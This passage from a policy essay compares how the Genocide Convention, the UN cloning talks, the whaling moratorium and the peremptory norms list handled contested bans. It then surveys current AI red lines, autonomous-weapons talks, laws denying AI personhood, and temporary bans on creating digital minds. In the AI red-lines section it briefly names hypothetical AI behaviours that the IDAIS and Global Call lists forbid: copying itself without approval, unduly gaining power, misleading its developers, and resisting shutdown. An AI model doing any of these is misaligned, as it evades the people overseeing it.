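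The designers of a short list could use Simma's distinction to state that the enforcer tolerates digital minds without approving of them. That would partly answer people who object to what the enforcer does in humanity's name. But it wouldn't answer people who want to protect the minds, because a laboratory can do the same things to a mind whether the law approves of those things or only tolerates them.

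### Four attempts to agree on a ban

The table compares three negotiations and one list that legal experts compiled.

| Case | Admission rule | Dispute | Outcome | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention, 1948 | Majority votes on the text, but major sponsors wanted unanimity | Whether to protect political groups and cultures | Neither included | Governments that persecuted opponents or suppressed minority cultures |
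| UN cloning talks, 2001–2005 | Consensus sought for a treaty, majority vote for a declaration | Whether to ban cloning for research as well as for reproduction | No treaty, only a non-binding declaration | Countries that allowed research cloning |
| Whaling moratorium, 1982 | Three-quarters of the votes, with a right to object | Whether to stop all commercial whaling | Ban adopted, with exemptions for objectors | Mostly opponents of whaling |
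| Peremptory norms, 2022 | Acceptance by a very large and representative majority of states | Which rules no treaty may override | Eight norms | According to feminist critics, men |

### Genocide: trading a clause for signatures

The General Assembly's Sixth Committee, which handles legal matters, wrote the final text of the Genocide Convention in late 1948. According to a report by the New Zealand government, which took part, the committee first voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to include political groups among those protected. Eastern European and some Latin American states had objected that political groups are less stable than national or religious ones. Delegates also argued that protecting them would hamper governments in dealing with subversive movements at home.

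The United States had been the main supporter of protecting political groups, but it later asked the committee to remove them from the Genocide Convention because many states would otherwise reject it. The committee did so by 22 votes to 6, with 12 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *Hundred and thirty-third meeting* (1948), the American delegate, Ernest Gross, said his delegation had given up the clause to win unanimous approval. He was surprised when the Soviet Union abstained anyway. A week later, the General Assembly adopted the convention unanimously.

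The reversal clearly illustrates the weak claim, that requiring unanimity favors a ban's opponents. Only three states had voted against protecting political groups, but they got their way without a formal veto because the majority wanted every state to sign and expected some to stay out if the protection remained.

Cultural genocide, which meant deliberately destroying a group's language, religion or culture, is a weaker example because it would also have failed under simple majority rule. The Soviet Union and Poland pressed to include it, and United Nations minutes show that France and Britain opposed it. Critics said it raised difficult questions about the treatment of minorities and should be treated as a human rights issue. The committee voted 25 to 16 to leave it out, with 4 abstentions.

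Each omission spared some governments an accusation they had reason to fear. A government that killed dissidents would not want a treaty to protect political groups, and a government that ruled colonies or suppressed minority languages would not want one to protect cultures. These governments may have wanted to stay free to commit such acts even if they didn't think the acts were good. In that case, they would have opposed a ban without holding a permissive philosophy.

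The omissions also affected how courts interpreted what remained. The legal scholar Schabas explains in *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* that the drafters voted down an amendment against forcing members of a group to flee their homes. Judges later cited such debates when they ruled that "ethnic cleansing" is generally not genocide. Similarly, if the designers of a global list considered and rejected a clause on digital minds, an enforcer might conclude that the list's ban on torture was never meant to cover such minds, even if its wording could. The enforcer would have less reason to read the ban narrowly if the designers had never discussed digital minds.

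How much the drafters meant to exclude is disputed. They kept one act often linked with cultural genocide, the forcible transfer of children from one group to another. Opinio Juris' *The Genocide Case Against Putin is Stronger Than You Probably Think* (2025) challenges the view that the drafters excluded all cultural genocide, arguing that scholars have cited the drafting history without studying it closely.

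Schabas thinks other law has since filled most of the gaps. In the 1990s, states greatly expanded the definition of crimes against humanity, which now covers many kinds of groups and applies in peacetime as well as in war. In 2018, for example, a UN-backed tribunal in Cambodia convicted two Khmer Rouge leaders of genocide against ethnic minorities and treated the regime's killing of supposed political enemies as crimes against humanity. Both men received life sentences, so they were punished despite the missing clause. But the expansion took half a century, and it was possible only because states could create new law outside the convention. A minimal enforcer could apply only new laws that passed the list's admission rule.

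One disputed ban entered the convention after the drafters narrowed it. New Zealand opposed a ban on inciting genocide because it feared governments would use the ban to restrict free speech. The final text covers only "direct and public incitement", and Schabas notes that the two adjectives limit the conflict with freedom of expression. New Zealand lost the vote on the ban but still voted for the convention.

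### Cloning: losing the ban that everyone wanted

In December 2001, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning, which would produce a child genetically identical to someone else. Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reports that all UN members agreed on the terms of a treaty. They disagreed about research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and destroy it in the process.

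The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists two draft resolutions from 2003. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other states sponsored one that sought to ban all human cloning. Fourteen states, including Belgium, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, sponsored another that would have banned reproductive cloning and let each country set its own rules on cloning for research. That November, Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, so the committee voted on neither draft. The General Assembly then returned the subject to its agenda for the following year.

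In 2004 the negotiators gave up on a cloning treaty and began work on a declaration. The General Assembly adopted it on March 8, 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that thinks research cloning violates human dignity can read this as a total ban, while one that disagrees can read it as allowing the research. South Africa's delegate said the wording was deliberately ambiguous so that countries could continue their research.

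The declaration is not binding, and the United Kingdom, South Korea and India all said it would not change their policies, according to the United Nations' summary of delegates' statements from the day of the vote. The restrictive side got a statement in its favor and the permissive side could continue its research, but there was no treaty against reproductive cloning, which both sides had wanted.

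Each side blamed the other. The British delegate said the Assembly had missed its chance because some states refused to accept that others might allow strictly controlled research. Singapore's delegate said opponents of all cloning had "hijacked" an initiative that still had unanimous support. Costa Rica's delegate replied that a small group of states had made consensus impossible by rejecting any reference to human life. Both accounts may be right, since a treaty was possible if either side gave in.

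The preferences of the two sides in the cloning debate match those of the two imaginary blocs described earlier, one of which would accept a ban on invasion only if the enforcer also banned digital minds. The United States argued that banning only reproductive cloning would in effect authorize people to create embryos in order to destroy them. If its allies agreed, they had reason to prefer no treaty to a partial one. Simma's distinction might have helped, because a clause saying that the treaty neither approved nor condemned research cloning would have addressed the worry about authorization. But the clause would not have satisfied Nigeria's delegate, who objected to sacrificing one human life to serve another.

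A country's vote on a text can also be a poor guide to its views on the act itself. Norway banned both kinds of cloning at home but voted against the declaration because it lacked consensus. Spain sponsored the total ban in 2003, but by 2005 its new government favored research cloning and voted no. If the Assembly had adopted an irreversible ban in 2003, that government would have been bound by it.

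Losing the cloning treaty has done little visible harm so far. Nobody has verified any claim that a cloned baby has been born, and many countries ban reproductive cloning under their own laws. Supporters of a short list can still cite the talks as a good argument against adding a contested ban to an agreed one. A similar dispute over digital minds could block a global ban on engineered plagues, which would be much more dangerous than losing the cloning treaty.

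### Whaling: a contested ban that passed

Governments created the International Whaling Commission in 1946. According to Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling, a defining moment, turns 40* (2026), it began as a "whaler's club" of the 14 biggest whaling nations. By 1982 it had 38 members, many of which had no whaling industry to protect. Changing its catch limits required three-quarters of the votes, and that July members voted 25 to 7 to phase out commercial whaling. Reuters reported that Japan and the Soviet Union, the two leading whaling nations, strongly opposed the ban.

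The Christian Science Monitor's *Whaling authority pushes a touchy ban on hunting* (1982) reported a Japanese warning that a ban would break up the commission and bring back a free-for-all. The commission survived, in part because member governments that objected in time were legally exempt from the ban. According to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983.

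Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened to restrict Japanese fishing in American waters. It then began hunting under a provision that lets governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic program at the time was not for scientific research. Japan left the commission in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters.

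Norway relied on its original objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland had not objected in 1982, so it could not do the same. It left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and applied to rejoin in 2002 with a reservation exempting it from the ban. The commission at first refused by 25 votes to 20, The Independent reported, but Iceland rejoined later that year. In the reservation, published in the commission's *2002 Special Meeting*, Iceland promised not to whale commercially before 2006. Mexico responded that it would not regard Iceland as a member, according to Dutch government treaty records.

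The table adds up catches from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* for selected years. It omits whaling by indigenous communities and illegal or unconfirmed catches, and counts each Antarctic season in the year it began.

| Year | Under an objection or reservation | Under a scientific permit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,176 | 185 | 6,361 |
| 1987 | 1,182 | 373 | 1,555 |
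| 1991 | 0 | 288 | 288 |
| 1996 | 388 | 517 | 905 |
| 2000 | 487 | 532 | 1,019 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,282 | 1,921 |

Catches fell by 95% in five years, then rose as whalers used the exemptions, but in 2005 they were still well below the 1986 level. *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland between 1986 and August 2024, or roughly 1,200 a year. Whalers killed about 70,000 a year at the industry's peak, according to Humane Society International.

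The ban explains only part of this decline. Mongabay notes that commercial whaling was already shrinking by the 1970s because whales had become scarce and consumers' preferences had changed. About half of the fall between 1986 and 1991 came from the Soviet Union, which took 3,028 whales in the 1986/87 Antarctic season and none in later seasons. The ban never legally bound the Soviet Union, which had objected to it, and Russia has never withdrawn that objection. The ban did more to reduce Japan's catch, but Japan accepted it only after the United States applied economic pressure.

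The three-quarters rule has protected the commercial whaling ban since 1982. *Another close call* reports that in 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary", far short of the three-quarters majority needed to repeal it. Earth Island Institute's *IWC rejects Japan's push for commercial whaling* reports that Japan's proposal to lift the ban lost by 41 votes to 27 at a later meeting in Brazil. Ganghof argued about tax rates that a rule that makes change difficult favors whatever is already in place. The three-quarters rule likewise favored whalers until the ban was adopted in 1982 and has favored their opponents since.

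Both sides also had reason to bring in new members who would vote with them. Opponents of whaling accused Japan of using foreign aid to buy votes, and Japan denied it.

Whether the ban was justified depends partly on what people think was wrong with whaling. A ban on hunting scarce species made sense to people worried about extinction, but they had less reason to protect the minke whale, which Norway said was numerous enough to hunt safely, according to EBSCO. Others think it is wrong to kill a whale for profit, however many whales there are. The moratorium gave both groups the same rule, and they began to disagree once some whale populations recovered. People who want to ban digital minds could split in the same way if researchers found a reliable way to prevent their suffering.

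### Peremptory norms: a short list that already exists

International law already has something close to a prohibition list in its *peremptory norms*, the rules that states may not set aside by agreement. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that conflicts with one of these norms is void, so two governments could not make a valid treaty to trade slaves.

In 2022, the International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 legal experts, adopted conclusions on how to identify norms that allow no exceptions. The international community of states "as a whole" must accept that a norm has this status. The commission explained that this requires a very large and representative majority of states, but not every state, so no single state can veto a norm. A state that has always objected to the norm is still bound by it.

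The commission attached a list of eight norms:

- the prohibition of aggression
- the prohibition of genocide
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid
- the prohibition of slavery
- the prohibition of torture
- the right of self-determination

It chose these norms because it had called them peremptory in its earlier work, and it said the list was not exhaustive. A norm can therefore have the same legal force without being on the list.

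The list resembles proposals for a minimal enforcer. Its ban on aggression corresponds to the night watchman's ban on invasion, and *AI 2040* also bans slavery and torture. None of the eight norms deals specifically with digital minds, human enhancement or space settlement. A contested ban can become undisputed, as the list's ban on slavery did. Stephen Douglas had wanted to leave slavery to each American territory. But states do not always obey the norms they agree on. The commission adopted its list the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

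### Whose consensus?

The legal scholars Hilary Charlesworth and Christine Chinkin had criticized the usual lists of peremptory norms, or *jus cogens*, almost thirty years earlier. *The Gender of Jus Cogens* (1993) argued that these supposedly universal rules reflect men's experience and priorities. The rules mostly protect people from governments and armies, but many of the worst harms women suffer come from husbands, relatives and employers, whom the rules barely reach.

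Charlesworth and Chinkin gave torture as an example. The UN's 1984 convention against torture covers severe pain only if an official inflicts it, orders it, or consents or acquiesces to it. A man who beats his wife just as severely falls outside the definition unless the state is involved. They also noted that lists of peremptory norms usually include racial discrimination but not discrimination against women. The 2022 list also omits discrimination against women.

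Their argument matters for any list that relies on agreement among states, because men led nearly all governments when these norms took shape. A harm that governments do not regard as a public matter may never come up for a vote. The list's designers could then believe that nobody disputes it after hearing from only some of the people it affects. Digital minds could be in a worse position, since they have no government. A torture ban that covered only officials would not apply to a company that tormented digital minds on its own computers, even if everyone agreed that the minds could suffer.

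Courts have addressed part of the criticism since the 1990s. International tribunals have treated rape as a form of torture and as a crime against humanity, and some courts have held states responsible for ignoring domestic violence. It is also hard to say how much of the original gap came from men's priorities and how much from ordinary disagreement between governments. Many states that joined the 1979 convention on discrimination against women rejected parts of it, some on religious grounds. A norm of full equality might have failed the admission test because of such disagreement, although Charlesworth and Chinkin could reply that men made those governments' decisions too.

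Charlesworth and Chinkin proposed norms that included rights to sexual equality, food, reproductive freedom, peace, and freedom from fear of violence and oppression. Governments that consider abortion a killing would reject a norm of reproductive freedom that protected it. Correcting the bias they see in the list would therefore mean overruling a major religious tradition.

Reproductive freedom also complicates the claim that leaving contested bans off a global list favors permissive outlooks. If the list omits abortion, the global authority doesn't forbid it, but each country still can, so a person who wants abortion to be legal everywhere gains nothing. Guaranteeing a freedom worldwide requires a global rule, just as a worldwide ban does.

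### What these cases can show

The table below shows how four proposals would have fared under different admission rules, counting only votes for and against.

| Proposal | For and against | Share in favor | Simple majority | Three-quarters | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect political groups from genocide (first vote) | 29–3 | 91% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Ban cultural genocide | 16–25 | 39% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
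| Declaration on human cloning | 84–34 | 71% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Stop commercial whaling | 25–7 | 78% | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A unanimity rule would have defeated all four, which supports the weak claim. But delegates vote differently under different rules. Some governments may have supported the cloning declaration only because it wasn't binding, and some whaling nations might have fought harder in 1982 if they had been unable to object. The 71% also leaves out countries that abstained or stayed away, and the 84 votes came from only 44% of the UN's 191 members at the time.

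Four cases are also too few to establish a pattern, especially since each was chosen to illustrate a particular outcome. Other cases, such as the consensus talks on autonomous weapons, might show different results. Power often mattered more than the formal rule. The committee dropped political groups after its most powerful member asked it to, and Japan accepted the whaling ban under American pressure. A small country with the same objections might have had no influence in 1948 and been unable to resist the whaling ban in the 1980s.

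The cases offer little support for the strong claim that permissive values would come to dominate. Research cloning stayed legal in many countries after 2005 but didn't transform them. By 2007 scientists could make similar stem cells from ordinary adult cells, which removed much of the reason for cloning embryos. The Soviet Union stopped its Antarctic whaling while it was still exempt from the moratorium, and Norway now kills far fewer whales than it did before the moratorium, even though it can set its own quotas. The Environmental Investigation Agency says demand for whale meat is falling in Norway. But these cases are a poor guide to what would happen if a list left out digital minds, because digital minds might make a society grow faster, and cloning embryos and hunting whales don't.

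The biggest difference between these treaties and a minimal enforcer is that states can opt out of the treaties or leave them. Norway could object to the whaling ban, Iceland could leave and return on new terms, and Japan could resign. These options weakened the ban, but they also limited the harm it could do if it was a mistake, and they probably made it easier to adopt. An enforcer that could stop any ship would have ended the catches made under objection and scientific permit. Japan and the Soviet Union would then have had much more reason to prevent the vote or the creation of the enforcer.

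If powerful countries had to agree before anyone could build the enforcer, its founders would have to give up bans they supported to get others to join, as the Americans did in 1948. Once the enforcer existed and nobody could leave, that pressure would disappear. A coalition with enough votes could then add contested bans without offering anything in return. Countries that expected this would have good reason to demand a veto before joining, even if they accepted every ban on the original list.

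## What current AI prohibition lists include and omit

Governments, scientists and campaigners have started to draw up lists of things nobody should do with AI, often called *red lines*. No global enforcer backs any of these lists, and most are not binding. But the people drafting them face the same choice as the designers of a minimal enforcer, between a short list that nearly every government would accept and a longer one that covers disputed acts.

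### What is on the lists

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society organized the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines against "universally unacceptable risks". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organizers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", which is very close to the short list's admission rule. They give ten examples of bans they think could win broad consensus but endorse none of them, because they want scientists and diplomats to settle the details.

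The March 2024 statement from IDAIS, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, uses a different test. The scientists were worried about catastrophes "within our lifetimes" and proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its developers about any of this. They called the list non-exhaustive and planned to add to it.

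The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these lists with the force of law. It bans practices that conflict with EU values and fundamental rights, such as subliminal manipulation, social scoring (rating people on their general behavior), and most live facial recognition by police in public places. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026. A single member government can't block a ban, because an EU law of this kind passes with a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 55% of member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

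The table also includes the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI and the talks between the United States and China, although neither has produced much of a list.

| List or talks | Test for a ban | What it bans | Closest it comes to digital minds, enhancement or space |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | The risk is "universally unacceptable" | Ten examples, including AI control of nuclear launches, mass surveillance and undisclosed impersonation of humans | No AI that people can't shut down after losing control of it |
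| IDAIS | Danger of catastrophe within our lifetimes | Five AI behaviors | No AI that copies itself without human approval |
| EU AI Act | Conflict with EU values and rights | Manipulation, social scoring, some biometric surveillance, sexual imagery | A warning that brain–machine interfaces could help manipulate people |
| UN dialogue | Agreement among participants | Nothing | Nothing |
| US–China talks | Agreement between the two governments | AI control over the use of nuclear weapons | Nothing |

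None of the red lines would ban creating digital minds, enhancing humans or settling space. Two of them do affect digital minds, but both are there to protect humans from AI. The rule against self-copying would stop a digital mind from copying itself, but a company could still make a million copies of it. The rule on shutdown would require developers to build only minds that humans could switch off immediately if they lost control of them. Almost no one objects to that while AI systems seem to be mere tools. Someone who believed that a digital mind had a right to life might object strongly, so a ban that looks undisputed today could become contested.

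The choice of test also affects which undisputed bans make the list. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) starts from human rights law and would ban AI uses that no safeguard could make acceptable because harm is inherent in their purpose. Its examples are biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. None of these is among the five IDAIS red lines.

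Global Partners Digital sees broad agreement on these bans, but such agreement can be shallow. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. The recommendation isn't binding, and the United States was not then a member. China supported it and still runs one of the largest surveillance networks in the world. The organizers of the *Global Call* cite the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning as a success that established a global norm, although it isn't binding and each side can read it differently.

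A vague word can serve the same purpose on an AI list. Hardly anybody would defend an AI system that "unduly" increases its power, because people can oppose that while disagreeing about which actions are undue. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, asks whether giving a persuasive answer or gathering more computing power for a harmless task would count. An enforcer would have to decide such cases before acting, which might reopen the dispute that the vague word had covered.

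### Narrowing a ban without dropping it

When no one has a veto, a disputed ban can pass as a compromise that neither side originally proposed, as the EU's ban on live facial recognition did. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban without exceptions, but national governments wanted to keep the technology for their police. The final law allows it for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. Parliament also wanted to stop police and border guards from using AI to read people's emotions, but the ban that passed covers only workplaces and schools.

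The talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention, are a test of a stricter rule. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) explains that any single country can stop an agreement.

Many governments favor banning autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law and restricting the rest, but they have had trouble agreeing on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on limiting the talks to "lethal" systems. Most other countries wanted to drop the word, partly because it might exempt weapons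 that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore preferred a definition that covered only weapons able to identify, select and engage a target, while New Zealand and the United Kingdom were among those who thought this could be too narrow. Bruun and colleagues attribute these arguments to the countries' interests in how much the talks would cover. A government that gets its preferred definition can keep its own weapons out of the ban without having to defend them.

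A group of government experts on autonomous weapons adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the countries that weakened the report by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer covers the design and development of the weapons. It refers to humanitarian law but not to other international law, such as human rights law. It also omits ethical considerations and whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes participants asking at the start of the year for previously agreed language on predictability and reliability to be restored, so some of these terms had already been removed by then.

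These cuts removed much of the disputed material. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, but the report no longer discusses predictability. The remaining text mainly restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Using such a weapon is already illegal, so the part every country accepted adds little to existing law.

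By then, 76 countries wanted to begin negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them belonged to the convention. They made up 55% of its members, which would have been enough to start negotiations if the convention decided by majority vote. In October, 163 countries backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That is 84% of the UN's members.

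In November the convention's members held a review conference, which happens once every five years. Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Early on November 21, the conference agreed to spend two more years working out an "instrument". Government experts will recommend whether it should be binding.

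The ban has therefore neither passed nor failed, and by default, countries that want to develop these weapons can do so while the talks continue. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes one of the organization's directors accusing some states of "weaponizing" consensus to prevent progress. A defender of consensus could reply that a treaty adopted over the objections of the United States and Russia would probably not bind either of them. Supporters could still take the ban to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, or write a treaty outside the UN, as was done for landmines and cluster munitions. Under a minimal enforcer, countries whose proposed ban was vetoed could not write a separate one that the enforcer would uphold.

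The talks support the weak claim about unanimity, but they do not show a permissive value system defeating a restrictive one. The opponents are mostly governments with weapons programs, and ABC News reports that Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing the technology. Pope Leo XIV wants quick action to restrict the weapons. If moral traditions held the vetoes instead of governments, this ban might have a better chance of passing.

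### The end-of-2026 deadline

Governments are almost certain to miss the deadline in the *Global Call*. Its organizers had hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would define a clear set in July. They had also hoped that a UN resolution or a joint statement by a smaller group of countries would then invite or launch treaty negotiations by the end of the year.

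UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities at the July dialogue, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. But the co-chairs' summary, which the UN published afterward, contains no list of bans. It describes convergence on the promise of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for cooperation. Almost every government can support these without giving anything up.

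On July 8, the day after the UN dialogue on AI governance ended, 180 officials, campaigners, academics and company representatives met in Geneva. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that some were still asking for agreed red lines, and that participants in a session on red lines stressed the need for a shared understanding of what a red line is. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* notes that the next UN dialogue is scheduled for May 2027.

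The *Global Call* reports more progress in its organizers' own workshops, where six risks came up every time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and harm to children. This is some evidence of convergence, though people who attend a workshop on red lines probably already favor having some. The inclusion of autonomous weapons also shows that agreement in a workshop is far from agreement among governments, since participants can agree that a risk is unacceptable without agreeing on which weapons to ban.

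The United States and China have agreed on less. In 2024 they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a September 2026 summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also planned a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that these arrangements lack enforcement and verification and would not restrain AI development in either country.

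Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the week of the weapons conference in Geneva. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chinese state media gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Trump, who calls AI "superintelligence", also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it. His government was apparently willing to accept the principle in conversation with one rival, but not to commit to negotiating a binding rule with 127 other countries.

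### Denying AI personhood

The global lists leave open whether digital minds can have legal personhood, but some American states have already ruled it out. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also covers plants, weather and astronomical objects. Much of the debate there was about whether the Great Salt Lake could have legal rights, but the law applies to digital minds too.

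A legal person, such as a corporation, can own property, make contracts and go to court. Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, such as Idaho's, prevent them from doing any of this. They do not restrict the creation of digital minds, and they may make it easier. A company that created a million digital minds in Idaho would own them as property, and none of them could sue it for mistreatment, claim wages or refuse to be copied.

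This result would suit developers best and satisfy neither side of the philosophical dispute. People who want a ban because digital minds might suffer would see suffering go unpunished, and people such as Shulman and Bostrom, who want society to welcome digital minds, would see them denied legal recognition. But a legislature could deny digital minds personhood, including the right to own property, and still pass a law against cruelty to them. Every American state has such a law for animals, which aren't legal persons either.

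If a state denies AI systems legal personhood, permissive values are also less likely to dominate, because a company could not tip that state's elections by mass-producing digital voters. The company's owners could still become very rich, though.

A state can allow digital minds on its own, but it would need its neighbors' help to prevent them. If Idaho banned their creation, a developer could run the same software across the border in Oregon and sell its services to people in Idaho. This is one reason people with a restrictive outlook are unlikely to accept local choice as a fair compromise.

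Some bans should clearly remain local. In China, companies that offer generative AI must show that their systems won't produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. If a global enforcer adopted that rule, it would silence people in countries where criticizing the government is legal.

### Why a ban is missing

A ban may be missing from an AI list because it met objections, because the drafters thought it could wait, or because they considered it outside their subject. The last reason probably explains most of the omissions on enhancement and space, since editing an embryo's genes doesn't require AI and settling another star system is a question for space law. These omissions are very weak evidence about whether governments would agree to ban either one.

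Creating digital minds is clearly within the subject of an AI list, and it is hard to tell whether the drafters left it out because they expected a dispute or because they saw no hurry. The scientists at IDAIS considered only catastrophes within our lifetimes and emphasized dangers to humanity, so they may have had more pressing concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, signed the *Global Call* even though none of its examples concern the treatment of digital minds or conduct in space. His group's *AI 2040* forbids slavery and torture among space settlers, in a scenario set decades from now. This suggests that someone can consider such rules important and still leave them out of a list for 2026.

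Disagreement may also have played a part. The organizers of the *Global Call* chose examples they thought could win broad consensus, so they would have had reason to leave out a ban on digital minds before anyone formally objected. Two-thirds of the AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues opposed a ban on AI with subjective experience, so a campaign that wanted researchers' signatures would have had reason to avoid the subject. But this is only a guess about motives. None of the lists mentions a rejected proposal to ban digital minds, whereas the evidence from the weapons talks includes named governments, deleted passages and a failed proposal.

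The absence of digital minds from these lists is therefore not a victory for the permissive outlook in the way that the stalled weapons ban is one for the military powers. Developers may do as they like for now in either case. But if drafters left out a ban because it didn't seem urgent, it may pass quickly once someone proposes it, whereas under a unanimity rule a determined objector can keep a ban off the list forever.

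Delaying a ban can create opponents to it. When governments began discussing autonomous weapons more than a decade ago, far fewer countries had a stake in building them. Campaigners now cite a growing number of reports that armies are using these weapons, and some of the countries developing them oppose binding rules. A company that earned most of its income from digital minds, and a government that taxed that company, would have a similar reason to oppose limits on digital minds.

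## Rules that fall between a permanent ban and silence

The weak claim assumes that designers can only ban an act everywhere and forever or leave it off the list. They could also ban it for a limited time, divide up territory so that each group lives by its own rules, let the act's opponents bargain for limits, or allow it under conditions. All four designs can give people with restrictive outlooks something they don't get when the act is left off the list. But each design needs a default for when people can't agree on the details, and that default can bring back the original bias.

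### Bans with an end date

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global ban, until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argued that nobody should risk a huge and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Nobody can calculate the risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness or of what suffering would be in a machine, and he thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it. He also warned that companies might find that an AI learns faster if failure hurts and it can't switch the pain off.

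Besides the ban, Metzinger wants governments and scientists to fund research into what suffering is. He lists four conditions that he thinks any system must meet to suffer, including being conscious and having a model of itself that makes the pain feel like its own. If engineers could reliably block one of these conditions, the system could not suffer, and the ban could then cover only systems that meet all four. Depending on what researchers learn, people might lift the ban before 2050, extend it, or replace it with narrower rules.

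The *long reflection* applies the same idea to every irreversible step. Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction, then take as long as it needs to work out what future would be best before doing anything it can't take back. William MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that such a period is unlikely but is a useful ideal to approximate.

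Both proposals depend on bans being easier to reverse than the actions they prohibit. People can lift a ban, but they can't undo the creation of a billion digital minds except by killing them or waiting for them to die out. The asymmetry is at least as strong for space, because nobody can recall a probe that left at close to the speed of light. It is much weaker for adults who enhance themselves, since most such changes end when the person dies. Delay also does irreversible harm when people die waiting for a treatment.

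Whether people can reverse a ban also depends on the rules for lifting it. The whaling moratorium was supposed to lead to a review by 1990, but it remains in force because lifting it takes a three-quarters majority. If people disagree about digital minds in 2050, the ban's survival will depend on whether it continues unless they lift it or ends unless they renew it.

The invented numbers from the earlier worked case show how much this matters. In that case, allowing digital minds had a 10% chance of losing 1,000, and banning them had a 90% chance of wasting 50. Suppose that waiting until 2050 wastes only 5, and that research has a 50% chance of settling the question by then. The last column again includes the 5% credence that a permanent ban would forfeit most of the future.

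| Policy | Expected loss | Expected loss if a permanent ban might forfeit most of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Permission now | 100 | 100 |
| Permanent ban | 45 | 292.5 |
| Temporary ban that continues unless lifted | 24.75 | 148.5 |
| Temporary ban that ends unless renewed | 54.5 | 54.5 |

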